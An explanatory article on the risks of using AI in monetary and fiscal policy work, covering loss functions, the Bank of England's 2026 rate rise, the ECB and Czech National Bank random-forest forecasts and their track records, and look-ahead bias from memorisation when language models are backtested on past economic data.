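# Risks of delegating central bank and fiscal policy analysis to AI systems

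## How interest-rate and budget decisions are prepared, and where AI enters

In most countries, a central bank conducts monetary policy, which means steering interest rates to keep inflation low and stable. Governments conduct fiscal policy, which means setting taxes and public spending with the consent of parliament. In both fields, a few people make the formal decision and a much larger staff prepares it. Economists estimate the current state of the economy, forecast where it is heading and work out what different choices would do. Artificial intelligence (AI) now does some of this staff work. Delegation means letting an AI system do part of the analysis, from sorting data to recommending a policy, and the risks depend heavily on which part it does.

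### Mandates, targets and the weight between goals

A mandate is the goal or goals that law or government sets for a policy institution. The Bank of England Act 1998 ranks the Bank's goals. It requires the Bank to maintain price stability and, "subject to that", to support the government's economic policy, including its objectives for growth and employment, according to the UK government's notice for applicants to the Bank's rate-setting committee. The government defines price stability by an inflation target, a published number that the central bank aims at over the medium term. The UK target is 2 per cent, measured by the twelve-month change in consumer prices. The US Congress has given the Federal Reserve a dual mandate of maximum employment and stable prices, without ranking them. Australia's arrangement is similar. In *Technology and the Future of Central Banking at the RBA*, Michele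 Bullock, governor of the Reserve Bank of Australia (RBA), gave the aims of monetary policy as low and stable inflation and full employment.

Goals for jobs and growth usually enter the analysis through the output gap, the percentage by which output lies above or below the level the economy can sustain. A positive gap means firms and workers are stretched, which tends to push prices up; a negative gap means some are idle. Nobody can observe the sustainable level, so staff have to estimate the gap, and they often revise the estimate years later.

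None of these mandates fixes how much lost output is worth one point less of inflation. Economists make that trade explicit with a loss function, a formula that scores outcomes by their distance from the goals, with a weight on each goal. A common form is

loss = (inflation − target)² + λ × (output gap)²

where λ (lambda) is the weight on output. Suppose one policy would bring inflation to its 2 per cent target but leave output 2 per cent below the sustainable level, while another would leave inflation at 3 per cent and close the gap. The first scores 4λ and the second scores 1. At λ = 0.25 they tie. With any smaller weight the first policy wins, and with any larger weight the second does. A committee of people can leave λ unstated and argue each case; a computer program that ranks policies by such a formula needs a number.

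### An interest-rate decision: the Bank of England in November 2026

In November 2026 the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee raised Bank Rate, the interest rate the Bank pays commercial banks on their deposits, by a quarter of a percentage point to 4 per cent. It was the first rise since 2023 (Popowicz, 2026, *Bank of England makes first rate hike since 2023*). The committee has nine members with one vote each and meets eight times a year.

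A change in Bank Rate takes around 18 to 24 months to have its full effect, according to *Monetary policy*, the Bank of England's introduction for the public. The Monetary Policy Committee can therefore do very little about inflation today and has to act on what it expects inflation to be later. The Bank drew the same conclusion a quarter of a century ago in *The formulation of monetary policy at the BoE*, which put the evaluation of medium-term inflation at the centre of the policy process. Rate decisions depend on an uncertain forecast, and most of the preparation goes into producing it.

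Staff begin with data, but official figures for a quarter's output appear only weeks after the quarter ends. Economists therefore produce a nowcast, an estimate of the current quarter or month made before the official figures appear. *The use of artificial intelligence for policy purposes* (2025), a report to the G20 governments by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, describes the method. A nowcasting model may use dozens or even hundreds of indicators, such as industrial production, surveys of purchasing managers and card spending. It condenses them into a handful of factors, each capturing a movement that many indicators share, and uses these to estimate output.

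The nowcast is the starting point for the baseline, the forecast path an institution considers most likely. Energy costs stood out in the November baseline, and Governor Andrew Bailey said they would lift inflation to around 5 per cent by mid-2027, according to Financial News' *Energy bills push Bank of England to 8-1 rate rise* (2026).

The next step is to assess risks, meaning what might push the economy off the baseline. The two risks identified in Danske Bank's *Bank of England* (2026) were a prolonged conflict in the Middle East, which would add to inflation, and second-round effects, in which firms and workers respond to higher energy prices by raising their own prices and wages. Evidence of second-round effects remained limited, but the committee judged that firms were absorbing the cost with buffers that would not last, such as energy hedges and thinner profit margins. The committee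 had to judge how soon these buffers would run out because no data series could settle the question.

The staff must also estimate what each policy option would do, and an ordinary forecasting model can mislead them. High interest rates and high inflation often occur together in past data because central banks raise rates when inflation climbs. A model that has learned only this correlation may predict more inflation when the rate is higher. To compare a rate of 4 per cent with one of 4.25 per cent, economists therefore use a structural model, which estimates the effects of a policy change from assumptions about how households and firms behave. These include how much families cut their spending when mortgages cost more and how often shops change their prices. Errors in these assumptions make the comparison wrong.

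Then the members vote. At the previous meeting, three had favoured a rise and six had not. In November, Popowicz reported, eight voted for the quarter-point rise. The ninth, Catherine Mann, wanted a half point, and Danske Bank found that even members who had voted the same way held different views of the path ahead. Bank staff brief the whole committee before each decision, so the members disagreed because they weighed the same material differently.

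The last step is to explain the decision to the public. The Bank publishes minutes of every meeting and, each quarter, the *Monetary Policy Report* (2026), which contains the analysis and projections that the committee uses. Outsiders can then compare the committee's stated reasons with the outcome.

They can also look for a pattern. A reaction function is the regular way in which a policymaker changes interest rates or budgets as the economy changes, and the best-known example is the rule that the American economist John Taylor proposed in 1993:

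interest rate = 2 + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × output gap

The first 2 is the interest rate, after subtracting inflation, that Taylor assumed would suit an economy in balance; the second is the inflation target. With inflation at 3 per cent and output 1 per cent above its sustainable level, the rule gives 2 + 3 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 6 per cent. Inflation enters twice, so an extra point of it raises the prescribed rate by one and a half points, which makes borrowing more expensive even after inflation. Central banks consult such rules but are not bound by them. The result depends heavily on staff estimates of the output gap, which nobody can observe. If the true gap in the example is 0.5 per cent rather than 1, the prescribed rate falls to 5.75 per cent, a change as large as the whole November rise.

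### A budget: from the revenue forecast to parliament

Budget preparation follows a similar sequence but is more political. Officials start with a forecast of the economy and use it to estimate tax revenue, projecting income tax from wages, sales taxes from consumer spending, and company tax from profits. They forecast spending on pensions, benefits and debt interest in the same way. Governments have an incentive to favor optimistic forecasts, because higher expected revenue leaves them more room to cut taxes or raise spending. Partly for this reason, many countries have given an independent body the job of producing or checking the forecast. In Britain this is the Office for Budget Responsibility, and in the United States the Congressional Budget Office provides Congress with its own estimates.

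Next, officials cost each measure by estimating how the tax change or spending promise would affect the public finances. The hard part is predicting how people will respond. A lower tax rate may lead people to work more or report more income, and the costing has to include a figure for the revenue this would recover.

The government then tests the total against its fiscal rule, a numerical limit on its deficit, debt or spending. The European Union's treaties, for example, set reference values of 3 per cent of national output for the annual deficit and 60 per cent for debt. Suppose an invented country has an output of 1,000 billion, forecast revenue of 400 billion and planned spending of 425 billion. Its deficit is 2.5 per cent of output, which leaves 5 billion of room under a 3 per cent limit. The finance minister proposes a tax cut that would cost 8 billion if nobody changed their behaviour.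 If the costing includes 2 billion of revenue recovered through changes in behaviour, the deficit comes to 3.1 per cent and the plan breaks the rule, but with 4 billion recovered the deficit is 2.9 per cent and the plan complies. Even without the tax cut, a revenue shortfall of 1 per cent, or 4 billion, would use up most of the room.

Some fiscal rules correct the deficit for the business cycle, so that a government need not cut spending during a recession. The correction depends on the estimated output gap. Suppose that each point of the gap changes the deficit by half a point. A country with a deficit of 3 per cent and an output gap of −2 per cent then has a corrected deficit of 2 per cent. If its economists instead estimate the gap at −1 per cent, the corrected deficit is 2.5 per cent, and the government may have to find savings even though the actual deficit is still 3 per cent.

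Finally, the minister presents the budget, and parliament debates, amends and votes on it. Members can reject a measure, but few can redo its costing, so they mostly argue about numbers that somebody else produced.

### Three kinds of AI

The AI systems in this field differ most usefully in what their makers train them to do.

The BIS explained that a machine-learning forecasting model trains on historical data, adjusting its internal parameters until its output fits the outcomes that occurred. The aim is to predict well on new data, with less emphasis on how the model arrives at its prediction. One popular type is built from decision trees. A tree for inflation might first divide past months by whether energy prices were rising fast, then divide each group by wage growth, and forecast the average inflation of whichever group the present month falls into. A random forest averages the forecasts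 of many such trees, each built from a random part of the data. A quantile regression forest estimates the whole range of likely outcomes instead of one number, which suits an institution that must consider risks as well as a baseline. The governor of the Czech National Bank, Aleš Michl (2026), presented such a forecast of Czech inflation in *Governor's Lecture at MIT*. According to the BIS, the flexibility of machine-learning models makes it hard for staff to tell which inputs drive a forecast, and so to explain why a model predicts that inflation will rise.

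Developers train language models on enormous quantities of text to predict the next word, and then train them further to answer questions and carry out tasks. The models can summarise reports, sort news stories by tone, write programs and produce forecasts. In the Czech National Bank's *First use of AI in inflation forecasting at the CNB*, economists asked two models what Czech inflation would be a year ahead. A language model can state a falsehood as fluently as a fact, and the BIS concluded that such models need human supervision, particularly in tasks that require logical reasoning.

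Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to raise a numerical reward. A researcher might place such a system in a simulated economy, let it choose the interest rate every quarter, and reward it for keeping the loss function low. Over many simulated years, the system makes the choices that scored well more often. The result is in effect a reaction function that no person wrote, and it depends on the weight the researcher gave to output in the loss function.

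Central banks also use the word "agent" in another sense. *Generative artificial intelligence in central banking*, by Araujo, Bruno and colleagues, uses it for software that carries out a chain of steps using language models. In one example, a user asks for last year's inflation in Germany and Thailand, and the software makes the question precise, splits it by country and writes the database requests. That agent has no inflation target to pursue. The kinds of AI also overlap because developers now use reinforcement learning to help train language models.

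### Four degrees of delegation

An institution can delegate this work to AI in four degrees. At the first, AI processes data, for example by finding errors in a statistical return or turning thousands of interview notes into an index. At the second, it forecasts, supplying a nowcast, a baseline or a range of outcomes. At the third, it recommends, which can range from assembling the arguments for and against a rate rise to naming the rate. At the fourth, it decides, and its output takes effect without a human vote.

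Official bodies describe their present use of AI as the first two degrees and parts of the third. Bullock denied any use at the upper end, saying "we are not using AI to formulate or set monetary policy". In the same lecture, Bullock described AI tools that extract signals from the RBA's conversations with businesses, improve its wage forecasts, and answer staff's policy-relevant questions from forty years of internal analysis. The last of these falls in the lower part of the third degree, because the answers can shape the advice that staff write. In *Central banks are confronting the AI dilemma*, Aziz (2025) drew the same line for reserve management (the investing of a central bank's foreign assets), where AI may summarise and filter but people decide. The BIS expects most institutions to begin with "copilots", assistants that leave staff directly in charge, and advises them to prepare for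 more autonomous agents that could take over narrowly defined tasks.

Advice and decisions are clearly separate in law but less so in practice. If the inflation target is 2 per cent and the baseline forecast puts inflation at 3 per cent in two years with interest rates unchanged, the forecast largely implies a recommendation to raise rates. A committee that keeps every vote may still rely largely on a model's output for its view of the economy. In *When central banks use AI, who is accountable?*, Mustacchi (2026) asks who answers for the European Central Bank's judgments if AI, which helps it collect, clean and analyse data, increasingly shapes the information behind its decisions.

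Several kinds of evidence bear on these risks. Surveys and live forecasting records show what institutions do, but they cover only a few years. Tests on past data cover many more episodes, although the model's training data may already include the outcomes. Theory can show that a failure is possible but not that it is common, and simulations let researchers observe a failure in an artificial economy. Measurements of shared error can show whether different models make mistakes at the same time, and tests of explanations can show whether officials can catch a mistake. Legal and policy documents specify who is accountable for a judgment, but not whether that person was able to check it.

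## AI models already used in policy work: surveys and live forecasting records

Dozens of central banks have described their own use of AI in questionnaires. The European Central Bank and the Czech National Bank have also published results from models that their staff run alongside the usual methods, so outsiders can compare the models' predictions with actual outcomes.

### What central banks report about themselves

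The Irving Fisher Committee, a group of central bank statisticians hosted by the BIS, ran one of the broadest surveys. *Governance and implementation of artificial intelligence in central banks* (Araujo, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) reports answers from 60 jurisdictions, collected between September and November 2024. Of these, 88 per cent already used generative AI, meaning systems such as language models that produce text, code or images. But just a quarter of respondents had several AI applications in production, while 63 per cent had only a few applications or some pilot projects and 12 per cent had none.

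In the 88 per cent figure, a bank whose staff translate letters with a chatbot counts the same as a bank whose inflation forecast depends on a model. Banks mostly used generative AI to write text and code. Economic modelling and sentiment analysis (scoring the tone of texts such as news reports) made up 32 per cent of the AI uses they listed, including pilots.

Respondents expected AI to matter most in cyber security, statistics and research over the following two years, and less in their core policy work. The committee's next report, Cova's *AI readiness in central banks* (2026), came out on 28 October. According to CEO Magazyn Polska's *Banki centralne stawiają na AI. Cyberbezpieczeństwo przed polityką pieniężną* (2026), central banks expected AI to have the largest effect in cyber security and a much smaller one in monetary policy.

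Monetary policy ranks low partly because of how central banks label their work. In the 2024 survey, they had made the most progress in research and statistics, particularly with nowcasting, sentiment analysis and outlier detection. Rate decisions start from a nowcast, so a bank can list a model under research even though its rate-setting committee sees the model's output before every meeting.

A smaller survey gives a more cautious picture. In 2025 the Official Monetary and Financial Institutions Forum, a think tank for central banks and public investors, surveyed a working group of ten central banks that together manage about $6.5 trillion. Finews.asia's *Limited AI Use at Major Central Banks* reported that more than 60 per cent of respondents said AI did not yet support their core operations, and that those using it mostly summarised data or scanned markets. NDTV reported that the banks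 furthest along with AI were the most cautious about it, and that the main fear was that AI-driven behaviour could "accelerate future crises". With only ten banks in the group, each accounts for ten percentage points. The survey also asked about currency holdings, so some respondents may have taken "core operations" to mean investing reserves rather than forecasting inflation.

Economics departments at central banks gave AI's impact on their work an average score of three out of five in Central Banking's *Economics Benchmarks 2026 report* (2026). That is nearly 50 per cent more than in 2023 and 2024, which puts the earlier score at about two. The trade journal also found that banks' approaches still vary. The SEACEN Centre, which trains staff for central banks in Asia, described a similar shift in *Artificial Intelligence in Central Banking* (2026), with central banks now concentrating on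 using the technology while protecting their data, almost a decade after the advances in machine learning.

All these figures depend on what the person filling in the form knows and is willing to report. In the Irving Fisher Committee's survey, individual departments had developed about two thirds of the AI projects and a dedicated unit ran only a fifth, so whoever answered for the bank may not have known about all of its AI use. Three quarters of the banks restricted the use of AI tools, which gives staff a reason not to report using them. Both effects would make the surveys understate use. Selection may make them overstate it, because a bank with an AI programme to describe has more reason to answer. The sample also leans towards Europe, where 48 per cent of respondents were based, compared with 6 per cent in Africa.

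The survey's age is also a problem. The Czech National Bank bought its first few dozen chatbot licences in 2024, the year of the survey. According to its *AI & Data Science*, the bank has since given all employees an AI assistant and some experts much stronger models. Survey responses from autumn 2024 would not reflect most of that growth.

The largest gap in assessing the risks of delegation is that a count of AI applications does not show how much a bank depends on them. A bank may run twenty tools unknown to its rate-setting committee, or a single one that shapes every forecast. To judge dependence, an outsider needs to know what a model does, where its output goes and how often it has been right.

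### The European Central Bank's inflation forest

The European Central Bank (ECB) has used a quantile regression forest as one of its tools for preparing monetary policy since the end of 2022, according to *Navigating uncertain times with the help of artificial intelligence* (Arce, Klieber and colleagues, 2026). ECB staff use the model to help produce the short-term inflation forecast and to judge how likely inflation is to come out above or below the baseline.

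The model uses about 60 indicators that ECB staff already follow, covering inflation expectations, costs, real economic activity and financial conditions. Lenza, Moutachaker and Paredes (2025) explained in *Quantile Regression Forests in Central Banking* that they chose the indicators with the Phillips curve in mind, the idea that prices rise faster when the economy is running close to its limits. They also added recent inflation. The model forecasts price growth over the next three, six, nine or twelve months.

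To grow one tree, the computer draws a random sample of past months. It finds the indicator and threshold that best separate months followed by high inflation from months followed by low inflation, splits the sample there, and repeats the search within each part. At every split it considers only a random subset of the indicators. Without that restriction, one powerful indicator, such as energy prices, might be the first split in every tree, and all the trees would make similar mistakes. A single tree tends to fit chance patterns in past data and forecasts badly, but combining many trees that make different errors improves the forecast because the errors partly cancel.

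To make a forecast, the computer runs the present month's indicators through every tree and notes which past months end up in the same final group. A past month that shares a group with the present in many trees gets a large weight, and one that rarely does gets a small weight. Instead of averaging the inflation that followed those months, the quantile version keeps the whole spread. For any inflation rate q,

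estimated probability that inflation will be q or lower = total weight of the past months that were followed by inflation of q or lower

Suppose, with invented numbers, that only five past months resemble the present:

| Inflation that followed (per cent) | Weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2.2 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 2.6 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 3.0 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 3.8 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

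The average forecast is 2.64 per cent. The ECB's charts show the range from the 16th to the 84th percentile, which should contain the outcome about two times in three. Here the cumulative probability passes 0.16 at 2.2 per cent and 0.84 at 3.0 per cent, so those are the ends of the range.

Staff then compare this range with the baseline. If the baseline were 2.6 per cent, in the middle of the range, the forest would not indicate a risk. A baseline of 2.1 per cent would lie below the whole range, and the ECB would read that as an upside risk, meaning a considerable chance that inflation will exceed the projection. Because the method only reweights past outcomes, this forest cannot forecast more than 3.8 per cent, whatever the indicators' values.

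Arce and colleagues checked the forest's warnings against core inflation, which leaves out energy and food, in the four quarters of 2025. In the second and fourth quarters the forest's range lay mostly or entirely above the official projection, a warning that the projection might be too low, and core inflation then came in 0.2 percentage points above it. When the projection lay nearer the middle of the range, it was closer to the outcome.

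This record covers only one good year, and the economists who reported it work for the institution that built the model. If the direction of each warning were chosen by coin toss, both would still be right one time in four. Newer data may also explain part of the success. The ECB publishes one projection per quarter, while staff rerun the forest several times. For the first quarter of 2025, they ran it on 17 October 2024, 29 November 2024 and 28 January 2025. The projection used information up to roughly the middle of the period between the first and last runs, so the last run had data that the projection lacked, and the middle run is the fairest comparison.

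A much longer test gave a more modest result. Lenza and colleagues trained the forest on data from January 1992 to the end of 2001 and made a forecast. They then added one month of data, retrained the forest and forecast again, repeating this across about twenty years of data, to December 2022. Over the whole period, the forest was about as accurate as the best linear models, in which each indicator always has the same proportional effect. It did better in some episodes and worse in others, and performed best on core inflation. The researchers concluded that the bank should use both kinds of model. They didn't have all the figures as first published, so some of the test data may include revisions that weren't available at the time of the forecast. They considered this problem limited because many of the indicators are published promptly and never revised.

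Lenza and colleagues also found that the forest's forecasts moved closely with those of the Eurosystem (the ECB and the national central banks of the euro area), even though only the Eurosystem's include staff judgment. They suggested that experienced forecasters already allow for some of the nonlinear relationships, such as thresholds, that a forest detects. But because the model uses the same 60 indicators that the staff watch, agreement between the two is weaker confirmation than it looks. The forest's warnings are informative mainly when the two forecasts differ, as they did in two quarters of 2025.

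The forest's forecasts reach people who vote on interest rates. Philip Lane, a member of the ECB's Executive Board, showed them in a speech in October 2024, on a chart that also included the staff projections, a survey of private forecasters and market prices, so readers could see whether the forest differed from the other sources. Arce and colleagues expect models of this kind to play a growing role, and they note that a flexible model may reduce the need for expert judgment, especially where experts now correct for the limits of traditional models. ECB staff have recently added a forest for nowcasting economic output.

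Lenza and colleagues listed dangers of plain machine learning, including a lack of explanations and the tension between predicting well and identifying causes. Because the forest does not identify causes, the ECB still needs a structural model to compare the effects of different interest rates.

### One forest against the Czech National Bank's economists

The Czech National Bank compares its economists' nowcasts of quarterly growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the economy produces, with those of a machine learning model. Both receive the same data and forecast on the same day. The economists may use all of the bank's models and their own judgment, while the machine learning model is a single random forest of 1,000 trees whose output nobody adjusts. Since the comparison began in 2023, the economists have missed by an average of 0.21 percentage points and the random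 forest by 0.22, according to EconoTimes' *Czech central bank AI matches economists in GDP forecasts* (2026), which reported on a speech by Governor Michl.

This is stronger evidence than a test on past data, because the model could not have learned the outcomes in advance and its builders could not adjust it after seeing them. But the sample is tiny. The BIS published the speech on 19 November 2026, so the contest covers at most fifteen quarters, from the first quarter of 2023 to the third quarter of 2026. An average gap of 0.01 points over fifteen quarters adds up to 0.15 points, so one bad quarter for the forest would be enough to produce the economists' entire lead.

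A rough calculation shows that such a sample can settle little. If we assume that the difference between the two sides' errors has a standard deviation of 0.15 points from quarter to quarter, the margin of error on the average difference is about 0.08 points either way. The forest could then be anywhere from 0.07 points better than the economists to 0.09 points worse, a wide range when the typical error is about 0.2. The bank would have to continue the contest for over two hundred years to show that a difference of 0.01 points was not due to chance. The record does rule out a forest that is hopeless at the task, but it cannot show that the two sides are equally good, and it gives little support to Michl's prediction that the machine will soon be better.

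The economists' forecasts may not be independent of the random forest's. The economists use all the bank's models, and the bank began adding machine learning to its nowcasting in 2023. If they see the random forest's estimate before making their own, the comparison measures how much they improve on it. On the present figures that improvement would be 0.01 points, and readers could easily conclude that the economists' work is unnecessary.

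Human judgment, however, may matter most in quarters like those of the pandemic, when lockdowns shut whole industries within weeks, and the contest began only after them. An economist in such a quarter knows about the lockdown from the news. A forest model can't account for the closures until they appear in its indicators, and even then its past data contain nothing similar. The Czech nowcast uses fast data such as electricity consumption and truck traffic, which would shorten the delay. A bank that dropped the human forecast after fifteen ordinary quarters would lose a safeguard whose value those quarters could not show.

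For now, according to the speech, "the judge remains human", although EconoTimes added that this could change. AI also helps the bank write its machine-learning code and retrain its forecasting models. A mistake in that work would be harder to notice than an odd GDP figure, because staff see the code far less often than the forecast.

### The inflation surge that the Czech forest missed

The same bank has built a forest model to forecast inflation, and its published test covers the kind of shock missing from the nowcasting contest. In *AI-Based Forecasting of Czech Inflation*, Blaha, Botka and colleagues (2026) adapted the ECB's design to a small economy that trades heavily with its neighbours. Their 72 indicators put more emphasis on foreign prices, foreign demand and conditions in Germany than the ECB's do. They trained the model on data from May 2002 to December 2010, made a forecast,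 added a month of data and repeated the process up to September 2025.

Blaha and colleagues also changed how the forest arrives at a single number. They took a weighted average of the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of the estimated range, rather than the usual median or mean. Every month the computer picks the weights that would have given the smallest errors over the previous twelve months, with recent months counting more. If inflation has kept coming in above the forecast, weight moves to the upper percentiles and the next forecast rises. The researchers capped the weights on the 10th and 90th percentiles at 15 per cent each, which keeps the forecast stable but also limits how far it can adjust to past errors.

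The errors below are for month-on-month headline inflation (the full consumer price index), in percentage points. The last column shows the simple or linear benchmark that did best at each horizon.

| Months ahead | Forest, median | Forest, weighted | Best benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.731 | 0.669 | 0.710 |
| 6 | 0.708 | 0.661 | 0.715 |
| 9 | 0.748 | 0.712 | 0.753 |
| 12 | 0.707 | 0.662 | 0.659 |

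The plain forest did not clearly beat the benchmarks. It was less accurate three months ahead than a formula that predicts inflation from only its last three values, and less accurate a year ahead than an average of about 500 small linear models. This agrees with the ECB's finding over its own full sample. The gain came from the weighting, which brought the error 5 to 8 per cent below that of the best benchmark at the three shorter horizons but made no real difference at twelve months. Only the six-month improvement over the benchmarks was statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The researchers had also tried three versions of the weighting and kept the one that performed best over these same years, which tends to make the chosen version look more accurate than it is.

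The fifteen-year average also obscures how the forest performed in the episode that mattered most. Between 2021 and 2023, Czech inflation rose above the range of likely outcomes that the forest had forecast six months ahead, which was meant to contain nine outcomes in ten. Michl, a co-author of the forest study who took office in July 2022, said inflation peaked at 18 per cent two months later. The forest's training data covered two decades of mostly low and stable inflation. As in the invented example with a ceiling of 3.8 per cent, it had no past months from which to build a forecast that high. Linear models can forecast values outside the range of their training data, but Blaha and colleagues reported that these models did no better in this episode.

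Once the surge entered the training data, the forest's range widened. The researchers concluded that the model is now well prepared for high inflation, citing how well it fits the surge after training on it. This is weak evidence, because a forest trained on data that include 18 per cent inflation can reproduce that figure. Its performance in a different kind of shock, such as a sudden fall in prices, remains unknown.

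The wider range also affects how officials should read the model's warnings. Blaha and colleagues measured upside pressure as the distance between actual inflation and the 95th percentile of the forecast, and found it somewhat higher since mid-2024 than before the pandemic. They read this as a sign that the risks have not fully returned to normal. But part of the increase may come from the inflation surge in the forest's training data, because a model trained on a surge will place its 95th percentile higher than one that wasn't, even when current wages and energy prices are the same.

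This matters because Michl used the forest to support a policy. In an MIT lecture in April 2026, he argued for keeping interest rates higher for longer and presented the forest as a way to quantify the danger of renewed inflation. The forest did not produce a recommended rate, and the bank's seven-member board still votes. But Michl helped build the model, interpreted its output in public and has a vote on the decision it bears on. If different people held those roles, each would have some reason to question the others.

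Michl's case for AI rests largely on the failure of the bank's previous tool, a structural model. By his account, in 2022 that model called for raising the main interest rate from 7 per cent to 8, 9, 10 per cent or higher. The board doubted it, partly because the model did not account for Czech companies' having begun to borrow in euros. The board held the rate at 7 per cent and aimed for a strong currency, and inflation was back at 2 per cent by February 2024. The members could overrule the model because they could identify something about the economy that it left out.

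The forest cannot replace that structural model, because it cannot compare the effects of a 7 per cent and a 9 per cent rate. Its own test shows that it would not have given warning of the surge either. The bank commissioned three independent teams to review its methods, and their main conclusion, published in 2025, was that it should use a variety of models instead of depending on a single main one. The evidence from both central banks fits that advice better than it fits making a forest the main model.

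### Data, text and the budget side

In other disclosed uses, AI gathers or sorts the information that forecasters use. Bank of Japan executive director Koji Nakamura gave the delay in official statistics as the reason for turning to AI. In *Using AI for Macroeconomic Nowcasting and Forecasting* (2026), he argued that AI can draw on large amounts of text to complement the official figures. Project Spectrum, an experiment by the BIS with the ECB and Germany's Bundesbank, uses generative AI to sort product descriptions into the categories of the consumer price index, so that economists can use large numbers of shop prices to produce an early estimate of inflation. Bank of Canada governor Tiff Macklem said in 2024 that the bank used AI to forecast inflation, economic activity and the demand for banknotes, and to track sentiment in parts of the economy.

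Systematic errors in sorting and cleaning data can distort a forecast, even though this looks like the safest work to delegate and a single mistake is usually harmless. If a language model regularly puts a product with a fast-rising price, such as coffee, in the wrong category, the error passes into the nowcast and then the baseline. A committee member who studies the final forecast has no reason to suspect the product's category. Institutions that buy the same language model may also share its errors. In a survey of regulators and financial firms between October 2025 and January 2026, 69 per cent relied on OpenAI, according to The Star's *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026).

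Neither the surveys nor the two forecasting records measure how much finance ministries and budget offices use AI. The surveys went to central banks, financial regulators and firms, and the records come from central banks. The International Monetary Fund, which advises governments on their budgets, has built chatbots that help people find and process statistics, as Araujo and colleagues noted, but that is a very different task from judging a budget.

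The central bank evidence helps show which budget tasks would suit such models. One is forecasting tax revenue, which resembles nowcasting. Receipts arrive regularly, and a ministry could run a random forest alongside its officials' forecasts and compare the errors, as the Czech National Bank does. The ministry should expect the same weakness in a year unlike any before it.

Costing a new tax measure is a different problem because the result depends on how people respond. A random forest could learn that response only from similar past tax cuts, and a country may have had one or two, or none. A live contest would not help much either, because officials rarely find out what a tax cut cost. They never observe the revenue that would have come in without it.

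## Tests of language models on past data

A live record of quarterly forecasts grows by only four results a year, so researchers test language models on past data to get results sooner. They pick a date, such as the third quarter of 2021, tell the model to forecast inflation a year ahead using only what people knew then, and compare its forecast with what happened. By repeating this for every quarter since 2000, they can collect about a hundred forecasts in an afternoon.

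Central banks test their ordinary models in much the same way. When ECB staff tested their forest model, they retrained it for each date and left out all later data. Doing this with a large language model would be expensive, because the model comes already trained and each date would require training a new one. Its training text runs up to a knowledge cutoff, usually some months before release. For a model released in 2024, that text includes years of articles about the inflation surge of 2022. This can cause look-ahead bias, an error in tests on past data that occurs when the model's training text includes information from after the date being tested.

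### How a little memory improves a score

Czech inflation peaked at 18 per cent in September 2022. Suppose that an economist in September 2021 forecast 3 per cent for a year later, and so missed by 15 points. A language model that recalled the peak outright would answer 18, and its perfect score would make anyone suspicious. Partial recall is harder to spot. Suppose the model would also have arrived at 3 per cent from the information of the time, but its answer leans slightly towards the outcome in its training data:

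forecast = (1 − w) × forecast without hindsight + w × actual outcome

where w is the weight on memory. At w = 0.2 the model answers 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 18 = 6 per cent. It misses by 12 points, three fewer than the economist, and looks like a fallible forecaster that noticed the danger early.

The same leak would be almost impossible to notice in a calm year. If inflation had come out at 2.5 per cent, the model would have answered 2.9 and been only a tenth of a point more accurate. Memory improves a forecast most when the outcome was most surprising, so in a test on past data it can look like skill at predicting turning points.

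### What language models have memorised

In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the name of an economic series and a date, and asked for the value. For dates before the model's training data cutoff, which they put at October 2023, it could reproduce US unemployment rates to a tenth of a percentage point and, for some days, the exact level of the S&P 500 share index. They found no such recall for dates after the cutoff.

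They then tried to stop GPT-4o from using its memory by telling it to ignore everything after 2010. For each quarter, it had to say whether US GDP growth would exceed 2.5 per cent, a threshold that splits past quarters roughly in half. The model was right 97.6 per cent of the time before 2010 and 98.0 per cent of the time after it, so the instruction made no difference. For quarters after its actual training cutoff, it was right 40 per cent of the time. Only a few such quarters existed when the researchers ran the test, too few to show that the model is worse than a coin toss. But a forecaster with a true success rate of 98 per cent would almost never do that badly, even over five quarters.

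Lopez-Lira and colleagues also proved that the model's answers alone cannot show how well it would have forecast without hindsight. An accurate forecast could come from skill or recall, and an inaccurate one does not rule out memorization, because a model that has memorized the right figure may still answer as a less informed forecaster would.

Models also recall some economic data better than others. In *Total Recall?* (2025), Crane, Karra and Soto of the Federal Reserve Board asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's model from June 2024, for quarterly US figures going back to the 1940s. They asked each question ten times and averaged the answers. The results were close to the official figures for unemployment and consumer price inflation. For growth in GDP and industrial production, they followed the broad booms and recessions but missed many of the quarterly swings.

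The model also mixed up different versions of the same figure. Statistical offices revise GDP for years after they first publish it. Whether Crane and colleagues asked for the first published number or the revised one, the model gave a blend of the first number and later revisions. This is a problem for simulations of past decisions. The first estimate for the end of 2008 showed the US economy shrinking at an annual rate of 3.8 per cent, and later revisions put the fall at more than 8 per cent. A simulated adviser for January 2009 that drew on a blend of the two would have information about the recession that the real advisers lacked. The researchers also found signs that the model's answers for one quarter were influenced by figures for later quarters, even when they told it to ignore the future.

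Hindsight can also bias tasks other than forecasting. Lopez-Lira and colleagues suggest asking whether an analyst's answer would change if the analyst knew what happened next. It would not change when sorting butter into the "oils and fats" category of the price index, but it might when judging the tone of a 2007 article about house prices, because a model trained on accounts of the 2008 crash may rate the article as ominous even if it seemed cheerful at the time. A central bank that uses a language model to score twenty years of news, and then feeds the scores to a random forest, brings hindsight into the forest's test even if it trains the forest correctly.

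### Remedies and their limits

Hiding names and dates is one remedy, but a model can still recognise the source. Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o the transcript of a call between a company and its investors, with all names, numbers, places and dates removed, and it identified the furniture maker Ethan Allen and the first quarter of 2018. With Apple's calls, it named the company every time and gave the correct quarter and year in 93.2 per cent of cases. A national economy is probably harder to disguise, since few countries have had, for example, 18 per cent inflation after decades of low inflation.

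Other researchers try to measure what a model remembers instead of removing it. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) asks models whether they recognise a past event and, if they do, asks for details that only memory could provide, such as a final score. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) proposes a statistical test of whether a forecast's apparent success depends on memorisation. Either method can show that a test is contaminated but cannot prove that it is clean, because a different question might bring out a memory that the first one missed.

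A more thorough solution is to train a language model only on text written before a given date. Researchers have built series of such models, but Crane and colleagues noted that they are much smaller than commercial models and lack some of their abilities. A small model's performance on 2008 would be weak evidence of how well the large model that a central bank would use performs.

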